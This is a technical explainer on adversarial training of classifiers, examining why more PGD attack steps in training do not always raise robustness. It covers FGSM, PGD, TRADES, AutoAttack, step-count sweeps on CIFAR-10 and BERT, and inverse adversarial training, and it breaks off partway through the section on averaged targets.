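# Why more attack steps in adversarial training can lower robustness

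## How adversarial training works and what its attack steps do

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. In ordinary training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's answer is on a training input, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. In adversarial training, an attack alters the input within a small limit before each weight update to raise the loss. The update then uses the altered input with the original label. The attack also follows gradients, usually for several steps. More steps make a stronger attack on a given network, but training with more steps does not always produce a more robust network.

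### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's label for a photograph by shifting the pixel values by 0.007 on the network's input scale. This is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

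Their explanation starts with a linear model whose weight vector has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$. If every input value shifts by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$. Each input value changes by only $\varepsilon$, but the change in the output grows with the number of values, and even a small image has thousands. Random noise of the same size changes the output much less because its effects mostly cancel.

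The same difference shows up in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with random shifts of $\pm\varepsilon$ lowered the error rate to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

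$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an input drawn with its label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is the perturbation added to the input. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

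The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which lowers the loss on whatever altered input the attack reaches. This input is the training adversary.

A weight update computed at the worst point might not lower the worst-case loss, since the worst point moves whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for continuously differentiable functions, a step against the gradient at the inner maximiser also lowers the maximum. Real networks meet neither condition exactly, because common network components put kinks in the loss and the attack reaches only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, and found that the loss on training adversaries fell steadily. The theorem applies to the true worst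 point, which is one reason it matters how close the attack gets to it.

### One step or many: FGSM and PGD-K

The cheapest attack takes a single gradient step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient here is taken with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The attack uses only its sign, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss according to the slope at $x$. If the loss were linear in the input within the budget, no other allowed perturbation could raise it more. But a network's loss is curved, so the slope at $x$ may not predict the loss well at a distance $\varepsilon$ away.

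Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. (The name comes from descending on the negative loss; the loss itself goes up.) PGD-$K$ applies this update $K$ times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the budget back into it. The first point $x^0$ is usually chosen at random within the budget around $x$ (a random start).

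A pixel with value 100 and a budget of 8 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If its gradient is positive, FGSM moves it to 108 in one step. PGD with steps of 2 might start it at 103 and move it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. By then the other pixels have moved too, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign. If so, the next step moves it back to 106, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

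For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Seven steps cover a distance of 14/255, and the allowed interval is 16/255 wide, so a pixel can move from almost any random start to either edge of that interval. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes 10 steps as common practice on this dataset and uses 10 steps of 2/255.

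PGD can reduce the accuracy of a network without adversarial training to 0%, according to *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). But the gains from each further step shrink quickly. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts, the loss rose fast and flattened after a small number of steps. They then repeated the attack from 100,000 starts on each of several images. The final points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same.

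### What each attack step costs

Each PGD step runs the current altered input forward through the network to get the loss, then runs backward to get the gradient at the input. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so the steps have to run one after another. $K$ steps add $K$ forward and backward passes to every batch, and the weight update needs one more of each. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) both count an iteration of PGD-$K$ training as $K+1$ times the computation of an ordinary one.

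The true multiple can be somewhat lower, because an attack step needs the gradient for the input but not the gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes less computation than a training pass. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10-step training takes 9 times as much computation as ordinary training. This was a serious obstacle in the early days. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that the 7-step CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues takes about four days on one graphics processor. Much of the interest in single-step training comes from the amount of computation that extra steps require.

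### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and soft targets

The last layer of a classifier produces a score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes.

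A soft target is a whole probability distribution that the model has to match. For a picture of a cat it might be 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 deer, which carries information about resemblance that the label "cat" lacks. The standard measure of mismatch between a target $q$ and an output $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

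The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the model's output for the cat picture is 0.4 cat, 0.5 dog and 0.1 deer, the divergence is about 0.21. When the target puts all its probability on the true class, the terms for the other classes are zero and the divergence equals $-\log p_y$, the ordinary cross-entropy. Training on a label is therefore the limiting case of training on a soft target, and training on a very confident soft target is close to training on a label.

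The best-known adversarial training method built on KL divergence is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss for one input, in the notation of *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

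The first term is cross-entropy on the clean input, which rewards predicting the correct label. The second penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the attacked and clean inputs, so the model's own clean prediction acts as the soft target. This target also shifts during training, because the weight update differentiates through both outputs.

The TRADES attack tries to maximize the KL term instead of the label's cross-entropy. An attack that started at $x$ would never move, because the clean and perturbed outputs are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the attack from $x$ plus a very small amount of random noise.

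The weight $\beta$ controls the tradeoff between accuracy under attack and accuracy on clean images. In their CIFAR-10 tests on a small network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Four counts that look alike

A single experiment can involve several kinds of "steps". Zhang and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs with 10 attack steps, then tested it with attacks of 20 and 1,000 steps. Methods that use inverse adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to lower the loss, add a fourth kind, the steps used to make those examples.

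| Count | What happens once per unit | What it does to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack steps in training | A training input moves along the gradient, weights fixed | Raises it |
| Attack steps in testing | A test input moves along the gradient, after training is over | Raises it |
| Steps for an inverse adversarial example | An input moves against the gradient, weights fixed | Lowers it |
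| Training epochs | The whole training set goes through once, with many weight updates | Lowers it, by changing the network |

The number of attack steps in training, the number in testing and the number of epochs can be set independently. Someone can train with one attack step and test with a thousand, or keep the attack at 10 steps and double the epochs. Attack steps in testing don't change the network, only how well the test exposes its weaknesses. Current work still uses attacks of different lengths for training and testing. For example, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains its baselines with 10 steps and tests them with 20, both with a budget of 8/255.

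### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The figure depends on the attack, so the attack must be named. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Those three figures are all upper bounds on accuracy against the best possible attack, because a harmful perturbation may exist within the budget even when an attack fails to find one. A test that repeats the training attack gives an especially loose bound, since training has lowered the loss at just the points that attack reaches. The extreme case is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes single-step training in which accuracy under PGD drops to nearly 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above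 the accuracy on clean images.

Adding steps to the attack used for testing often strengthens the test only slightly. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network had 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 56.43% under a 1,000-step one, a drop of less than 0.2 points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the same network with a mixture of methods and lowered its accuracy to 53.08%, more than 3 points below the 1,000-step result.

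Part of the reason is the loss that the attack maximizes. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes, and rounding can make it exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, however many steps it takes. This is one form of gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead attacks to successful perturbations that exist. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence on which their cross-entropy attack left 79.67% accuracy, while the full mixture of attacks left 40.22%. Dividing that model's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

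Their mixture is AutoAttack, and it combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that sets its own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls;
- the same procedure on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

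The first three attacks use 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack can query the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the four attacks to 49 published models without tuning for individual models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%.

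AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models there at a perturbation budget of 8/255. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top model in mid-2026 was still the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, who reported 74% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024. By comparison, the best accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is close to 100%.

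### Why more attack steps ought to help

Networks trained with more attack steps are sometimes no more robust than networks trained with fewer, and sometimes less robust, even when tested with AutoAttack. This is surprising because the min-max objective seems to imply that training should use as many attack steps as the compute budget allows. A weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss, so training against it lowers the wrong quantity, and a better inner maximisation should give a more robust model. Mądry and colleagues drew that conclusion and advised practitioners to "use the strongest possible adversary". Zhang and colleagues also expected more exhaustive solutions of the inner problem to give better defences.

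## How robust accuracy changes with the number of attack steps in training

The direct way to check this expectation is to train the same network several times, changing only the number of attack steps $K$, and then run the same strong attack against every copy. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, an image classifier with 28 layers and 36 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. During each run they measured accuracy under a 40-step attack on held-out images and kept the version of the network that scored highest. The final test combined two of the attacks in AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn.

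They ran the sweep once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images that a separate classifier had labelled.

| Attack steps in training | Step size | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
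| 8 | about 1.8/255 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | about 1.8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | about 1.8/255 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Robust accuracy rises with every increase in $K$, but by less and less. Gowal and colleagues report gains of 2.59 points from 4 to 8 steps, 0.75 from 8 to 10 and 0.51 from 10 to 16, though their table lists the first gain as 2.14. Each added step raises robust accuracy by about half a point between 4 and 8 steps, and by less than a tenth of a point between 10 and 16.

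The gain of 0.51 points is small but probably real. It is about twice the spread of ±0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues found when they trained the 10-step version ten times, and a similar gain of 0.46 points appears with the extra images. But they did not think the improvement was worth the computation. They used 10 steps in the rest of their experiments and wrote in a footnote that more steps brought no significant improvement.

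The one-step result is far below the others. One-step training is fragile, but with precautions it can reach robust accuracy close to that of multi-step training.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly reports that more attack steps in training raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. This happened with ordinary PGD training and with DALE, a method that adds random noise to each attack step.

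### A sweep from 5 to 40 attack steps

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, used up to 40 attack steps. They studied long-tailed data, in which some classes have many more images than others. In their version of CIFAR-10, the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest. They used a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one in the 2020 sweep. Their method, TAET, trains on clean images for 40 epochs and then on training adversaries for 60, with a loss that puts extra weight on the classes the network handles badly. The accuracies below appear to be averages that weight the ten classes equally.

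| Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 78.86% | 22.70% | 19.77% |
| 10 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% |
| 20 | 73.27% | 36.62% | 31.36% |
| 30 | 73.24% | 37.55% | 33.17% |
| 40 | 73.89% | 36.43% | 32.20% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack peaks at 30 steps and is about a point lower at 40. An epoch took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, so each attack step adds about 6 seconds. Going from 10 steps to 30 makes an epoch almost two and a half times as long and raises robust accuracy by 2 points. Wang and colleagues recommend 10 steps as the practical compromise.

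The fall from 30 to 40 steps is weak evidence that extra steps reduce robustness. Wang and colleagues give one figure per setting and no error bars. The per-class percentages in their other results fit a test set with 1,000 images in the most common class and only 100 in the rarest, trucks. Since each class counts equally in the average, ten more misclassified trucks would account for the one-point fall. They also tested the network from the last epoch instead of the best one, so the slow loss of robustness over long training may affect some rows more than others.

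The 11-point jump under AutoAttack from 5 steps to 10 is far too large to be noise, but the number of steps itself may not have caused it.

### Step count and reach

An attack that takes $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ can move a pixel by at most $K\alpha$, its nominal travel. Starting from the clean image, the largest change it can make is therefore

$$\min(\varepsilon,\; K\alpha)$$

With steps of 2/255, three steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255, so training never includes a perturbation of 8/255, even if that is the stated budget. Ten steps could change a pixel by up to 20/255, but the projection limits the change to 8/255.

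With a random start, the edge of the allowed interval that the gradient points toward can be up to $2\varepsilon$ away. The probability that $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ can reach a given edge is $K\alpha/(2\varepsilon)$, capped at 1.

| Attack steps of 2/255 | Nominal travel | Largest change from the clean image | Random starts from which a given edge is in reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 12.5% |
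| 3 | 6/255 | 6/255 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 50% |
| 7 | 14/255 | 8/255 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 20/255 | 8/255 | 100% |

A sweep over $K$ with a fixed step size changes both how often the attack recomputes the gradient and how far it can move the input. Shrinking the step size as $K$ grows keeps that distance constant, but no sweep can vary $K$ while holding both the step size and the distance fixed.

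Gowal and colleagues reduced the step size as the number of steps $K$ increased, but only up to 5 steps. Their rule was $\alpha = \max(1.25\,\varepsilon/K,\; 0.007)$, so above 5 steps the step size stayed at 0.007, or about 1.8/255. The nominal travel, $K\alpha$, was therefore 10/255 for the networks trained with 1, 2 and 4 steps, but about 14/255, 18/255 and 29/255 for those trained with 8, 10 and 16.

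Going from 2 to 4 steps without changing how far the attack could move a pixel added only 0.16 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone, which is within the noise, but 1.56 points with the extra images. Going from 4 to 8 steps added more than 2 points in both cases, but the attack could also move pixels farther, which may explain some of the gain. The comparison between 10 and 16 steps is the cleanest because both attacks use the same step size and can move any pixel from any starting point to either edge of its allowed range. The extra steps added half a point there.

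Reach probably has a much larger effect in the sweep by Wang and colleagues. They give 2/255 as their general step size, but the sweep probably used 1/255, because its 10-step results are identical in all five columns to the results for that step size in a separate table. Their attack starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of noise, typically a quarter of one pixel level, so five steps of 1/255 cannot get much beyond 5/255, while the test attacks use the full 8/255. The 5-step network also has the highest clean accuracy of the five, as one would expect from training with a smaller budget.

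One way to separate the two effects is to fix the number of steps and vary their size. Wang and colleagues did this with 10 attack steps in training. Doubling the step size from 1/255 to 2/255 doubled the travel from 10/255 to 20/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack hardly moved, from 31.17% to 31.05%. Once the attack could cover the budget from a nearly clean start, more travel made no difference. (For a step size of 3/255 they give 37.74% under AutoAttack but 36.20% under PGD. AutoAttack should be the harder test, so 37.74 is probably a misprint.)

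Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, also varied the travel while keeping the number of attack steps in training fixed. They used 30 steps with a random start and raised the step size from $\varepsilon/30$ to $\varepsilon/10$, which increased the nominal travel from $\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a network trained with the shorter travel could be significantly less robust than one trained with the longer travel. Liu and colleagues suspect that the random start is the cause, because it can push a pixel in a useless direction and an attack with little travel can't undo the push.

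Reach also affects attacks in testing. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which covers classifiers for network security data, 10-step PGD with very small steps was a weaker attack than a single full FGSM step. PGD became the stronger attack only when the step size increased.

### Why the curve flattens

When an attack can move far enough, a few steps cause most of the errors that a longer attack would. Liu and colleagues tested this on three image datasets, attacking networks with and without adversarial training. They set the step size to $\varepsilon/n$ for an attack of $n$ steps, so that the steps always added up to the budget $\varepsilon$. They then divided the error rate for each $n$ by the error rate for 30 steps, and this ratio levelled off at about $n = 5$ for every network.

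They concluded from this that training with 5 steps should work about as well as training with 30. Their measurement doesn't establish this, because they attacked finished networks. During training, the network keeps changing in response to the attack, and small weaknesses in the attack may add up over thousands of weight updates. Gowal and colleagues found a gain of more than 2 points between 4 and 8 steps, which suggests that 5 may be slightly too few, though part of that gain may be due to reach.

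The number of steps an attack needs also depends on how robust the network already is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the step at which each image first fails during a 20-step test attack. For a network without adversarial training, failures are concentrated at the first update. For a network adversarially trained with the same budget as the test, some images fail early and others only after many steps. A short attack is therefore probably adequate early in training, when the network has little robustness, and less adequate as training continues.

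Even against a robust network, very long attacks lower accuracy only slightly more than shorter ones do, as with the TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues tested. In *MemLoss* (2025), increasing the attack from 40 to 500 steps at test time lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by only 0.13 points. Training on the inputs that 500 steps reach therefore can't be very different from training on those that 40 steps reach.

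### Text classifiers and attacks without a budget

The clearest reports of harm from extra attack steps come from studies of text classifiers. A classifier such as BERT, a widely used language model, first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack in training can shift the embeddings along the gradient, just as attacks on image classifiers shift pixels. But the attacks in testing mostly swap words for similar ones until the classifier makes a mistake.

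Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, removed the projection from two such training methods, PGD and FreeLB, and called the results PGD-K++ and FreeLB++. Without projection, the only limit on the perturbation $\delta_t$ after $t$ steps is

$$\|\delta_t\| \le t\alpha$$

Every extra step therefore enlarges the budget. Li and colleagues varied the number of training steps, $t$, and tested with three word-swapping attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both PGD-K++ and FreeLB++. Robust accuracy peaked at 10 steps for PGD-K++ and at 30 for FreeLB++, then fell. They suggest that with too many steps, the classifier learns from perturbed text that no longer resembles its original data.

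Much of the rise in robust accuracy probably also comes from how large the perturbations can get. When Li and colleagues varied only the perturbation budget, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a budget of 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with no projection.

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran FreeLB++ for about 30 steps on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods and converted each perturbed embedding back into the nearest token. The phrase "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". They observed that training with too many steps causes frequent such swaps and makes adversarial training less effective.

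They give no accuracies for different step counts, so their observation doesn't show how accuracy changes as steps are added. Their example also used a step size of 5, which lets the attack travel about 150 in 30 steps, so it illustrates the effect of a very large distance as much as that of many steps. In image training, projection prevents this by keeping every pixel within, for example, 8/255 of its original value, so a picture of a cat still plainly shows a cat.

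How soon the decline begins for text is less certain. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with FreeLB++ on two sets of film reviews, using 10, 30 and 50 attack steps. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose between 10 and 30 steps, then barely changed between 30 and 50. On IMDb's long reviews, it was 39.5% at 10 steps, 49.8% at 30 and 50.2% at 50. On SST-2's single sentences, it was 41.9%, 45.6% and 45.5%.

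Clean accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 93.4% with 30 steps to 92.0% with 50, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that too many steps do harm. But the SST-2 test set has 872 sentences, so the drop is only about a dozen sentences. On IMDb, which has 25,000 test reviews, clean accuracy was 92.3% with both 30 and 50 steps. When the researchers varied the number of steps in their own method, robust accuracy rose slowly under two attacks but fell beyond 30 steps under a third, BAE.

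They argue that extra steps carry the training adversary too far across the decision boundary, the line where the classifier's answer changes. To test this, they used a word-swapping attack to produce sentences that a BERT classifier got wrong, and trained a new classifier on those sentences alone, with the original labels. It fitted them almost perfectly but scored only about 15% on clean test sentences. When they restored the last word the attack had changed, which put each sentence back on the correct side of the boundary, clean accuracy returned to about 93%.

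This set-up is extreme, because the new classifier trained only on a fixed set of attacked sentences and saw no clean ones. Guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so at 15% the classifier had learned something close to the reverse of the task. Ordinary adversarial training computes new attacks against the current network at every update, and successful attacks on images routinely cross the decision boundary without this result.

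Zhu and colleagues also added the restored sentences to the training data and took a single gradient step from each original and each restored sentence. On IMDb, this gave 58.3% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 50.2% for 50 steps of FreeLB++. The extra training data may explain part of the difference, but the result still fits the view that the attack's end point matters more than its number of steps.

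### Where the curve turns down

When image classifiers train on projected attacks with ordinary labels, robust accuracy usually rises steeply with the number of attack steps and then flattens. The steep rise ends roughly where the attack can move any pixel to either edge of the budget, which requires 8 steps of 2/255 from a random start. Going from 10 to 16 steps added half a point in one sweep, and going from 10 to 30 added 2 points in the other. Neither sweep shows a drop that clearly exceeds its noise. In this kind of training, stronger attacks therefore mostly give better defences, as expected, but extra steps soon add very little.

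More attack steps are more likely to lower robust accuracy when they also let the perturbation grow beyond what the test allows. The clearest example is text training without projection. A milder version occurs with images when the training budget is larger than the test budget, which can lower robust accuracy even if the number of steps stays the same. Gowal and colleagues kept the 10 attack steps and tested at 8/255, but raised the training budget from 8/255 to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255. On CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training rose slightly, from 50.80% to 51.65% and 51.81%. With TRADES, it rose from 51.91% to 52.80% and then fell to 52.50%. When the extra images were added, TRADES lost robustness at each increase, from 59.45% to 59.21% and 58.64%.

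These sweeps cover 32×32-pixel images and BERT-based text classifiers, so the curve may flatten at a different point for larger images and models. In all of them, the training target is the label, which does not change with the number of attack steps.

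## Inverse adversarial examples and the high-likelihood region

Methods such as TRADES train on the fixed label but also use the network's own output on the clean input as a target. If the network misclassifies that input, this target is wrong. In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this by taking the target from an inverse adversarial example, an input altered to lower the loss.

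### Bad targets from misclassified images

Suppose a network's output for a clean cat picture is 0.3 cat, 0.6 dog and 0.1 deer. The KL term in TRADES then trains the network to classify the attacked picture as a dog. This conflicts with the cross-entropy term on the clean picture until the network learns to classify that picture correctly, which also improves the KL target. A ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained with TRADES misclassified about 18% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. The share is probably lower among the training images, which supply the KL targets.

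To show that these images are a weak point, they ranked the test images by clean loss, split them into halves and attacked both. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell much faster in the high-loss half as the attack's budget grew. With TRADES and a budget of 8/255, accuracy differed by 73.6 points between the halves. Overall accuracy under this kind of attack was 52.21%, so it must have been roughly 89% in the low-loss half and 15% in the high-loss half.

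This result shows where the failures occur, but it doesn't show that matching outputs causes them. Images with a high clean loss tend to lie near a decision boundary, so they would fail first under almost any training method. A better test is whether training with a different target makes the network more robust.

### Moving an input down the loss

An inverse adversarial example comes from PGD with the sign reversed:

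$$\check{x}^{t+1} = \Pi'\big(\check{x}^t - \alpha'\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\check{x}^t} L_{\mathrm{inv}}(\check{x}^t,y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi'$ keeps the input within a separate budget $\varepsilon'$ of the clean image, and $\alpha'$ is the size of each descent step. Descent moves the input away from the decision boundaries and into the high-likelihood region of its class, where the network assigns that class a very high probability. "Likelihood" here refers only to the network's output. To a person, the altered images look the same as the originals, not more typical of their class.

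The inverse budget is 4/255, half the attack's, according to Dong and colleagues' supplementary material (2023). In inverse adversarial training (IAT), the instance-wise version of the method, each image gets its own perturbation from five descent steps of 2/255. Two steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, and the other three can correct the direction. The adversarial examples used for training still come from ten attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

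The loss that the descent lowers is not plain cross-entropy. It has a second part that compares features, the numbers that enter the network's last layer:

$$L_{\mathrm{inv}}(\check{x},y) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(\check{x}),y) + \beta\Big[\|F_\theta(\check{x})-F_\theta(x)\|_1 - \|F_\theta(\check{x})-F_\theta(\hat{x})\|_1\Big]$$

$F_\theta$ gives the features, $\hat{x}$ is the training adversary made from the same image, and $\beta$ is 1 and unrelated to the $\beta$ in TRADES. The bracketed term is small when the inverse example's features are close to those of the clean image and far from those of the training adversary. Dong and colleagues added this term partly to keep the inverse example from reaching extremely high confidence, which would make the soft target nearly the same as the label.

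It is less clear how strongly the bracket can do this. Suppose a feature has value 2 for the clean image and 5 for the training adversary. If its value for the inverse example is 3, it contributes 1 − 2 = −1 to the bracket. At 2 it contributes 0 − 3 = −3, and at 1 or 0 it still contributes −3. The term therefore pushes features from the adversary's side back toward the clean image's value, but stops pushing once they pass it. It may steer the descent away from some high-confidence points, but it doesn't cap confidence directly.

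### The training loss

The weight update uses the training adversary twice, once with the label and once with a soft target $p$:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(\hat{x}),y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,f_\theta(\hat{x})\big)$$

In the simplest case, $p$ is the network's output on the inverse example, $f_\theta(\check{x})$. Unlike the TRADES loss, this one has no term for accuracy on the clean image. The weight $\lambda$ is 3.5 on CIFAR-10, and raising it improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

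With $p$ held fixed, the two terms act like a single cross-entropy with a blended target:

$$\frac{e_y + \lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $e_y$ is the label written as a distribution, with probability 1 on the true class. At $\lambda = 3.5$ the label has 22% of the weight and the soft target 78%. If $p$ were the clean output from the cat example, the blended target would be about 0.46 cat and 0.47 dog, which slightly favours the wrong class. If descent changed the output to 0.5 cat, 0.4 dog and 0.1 deer, the blend would be 0.61 cat and 0.31 dog. Descent can't correct every target, because an image that the network gets badly wrong may stay misclassified after a change of only 4/255.

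### One perturbation for each class

Five descent steps per image add noticeably to the cost of training. Dong and colleagues therefore designed a cheaper version, universal inverse adversarial training or UIAT, in which all images of a class share one perturbation. CIFAR-10 needs only ten of these. For each batch of 128 images, the algorithm

1. makes a training adversary for each image with the usual ten attack steps;
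2. adds the current perturbation for the image's class to each clean image, which gives the inverse examples;
3. adds up the inverse losses within each class and moves that class's perturbation one descent step of 4/255, projected back into the 4/255 budget;
4. updates the weights.

Training starts each perturbation as faint random noise and never resets it, so each batch continues from the previous batch's perturbation. "Single-step" therefore means one step per batch, not one step in total. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 391 batches per epoch, so each class perturbation goes through about 39,000 descent steps over 100 epochs. In the published pseudocode, the inverse examples for a batch use the perturbation before that batch updates it, so they depend entirely on steps from earlier batches.

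Those 39,000 steps don't accumulate like the steps of one long attack, however, because each step is as large as the budget. Two steps in the same direction can move a pixel's perturbation from one end of its allowed range to the other, erasing the effect of earlier steps. The perturbation therefore mostly reflects recent batches and changes with the network's weights.

Sharing a perturbation raises confidence less than fitting one to each image. The supplementary material gives the probability of the true class for three example images:

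| Image | Clean | Own inverse perturbation | Class-wide perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 66.23% | 74.91% | 68.59% |
| Horse | 90.96% | 97.70% | 96.18% |
| Ship | 88.09% | 94.05% | 93.20% |

The shared perturbation achieves most of the gain for the horse and the ship, but about a quarter of it for the airplane. These images show that the inverse example is often only moderately more confident than the clean image, though three chosen images can't establish an average.

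On a ResNet-18, an epoch takes 2.83 minutes with IAT, 2.20 with UIAT and 2.57 with TRADES. All three use ten attack steps, and IAT and UIAT differ mainly in the number of descent steps.

### Averaged and frozen targets

The network's output on an inverse example can change a good deal from one epoch to the next. UIAT smooths these changes late in training by averaging. From epoch 75 of 100, the target for each image is

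$$p^{(t)} = 0.9\,p^{(t-1)} + 0.1\,f_\theta(\check{x})$$

where $t$ counts epochs, not attack or descent steps. The influence of any one epoch's output roughly halves every seven epochs.

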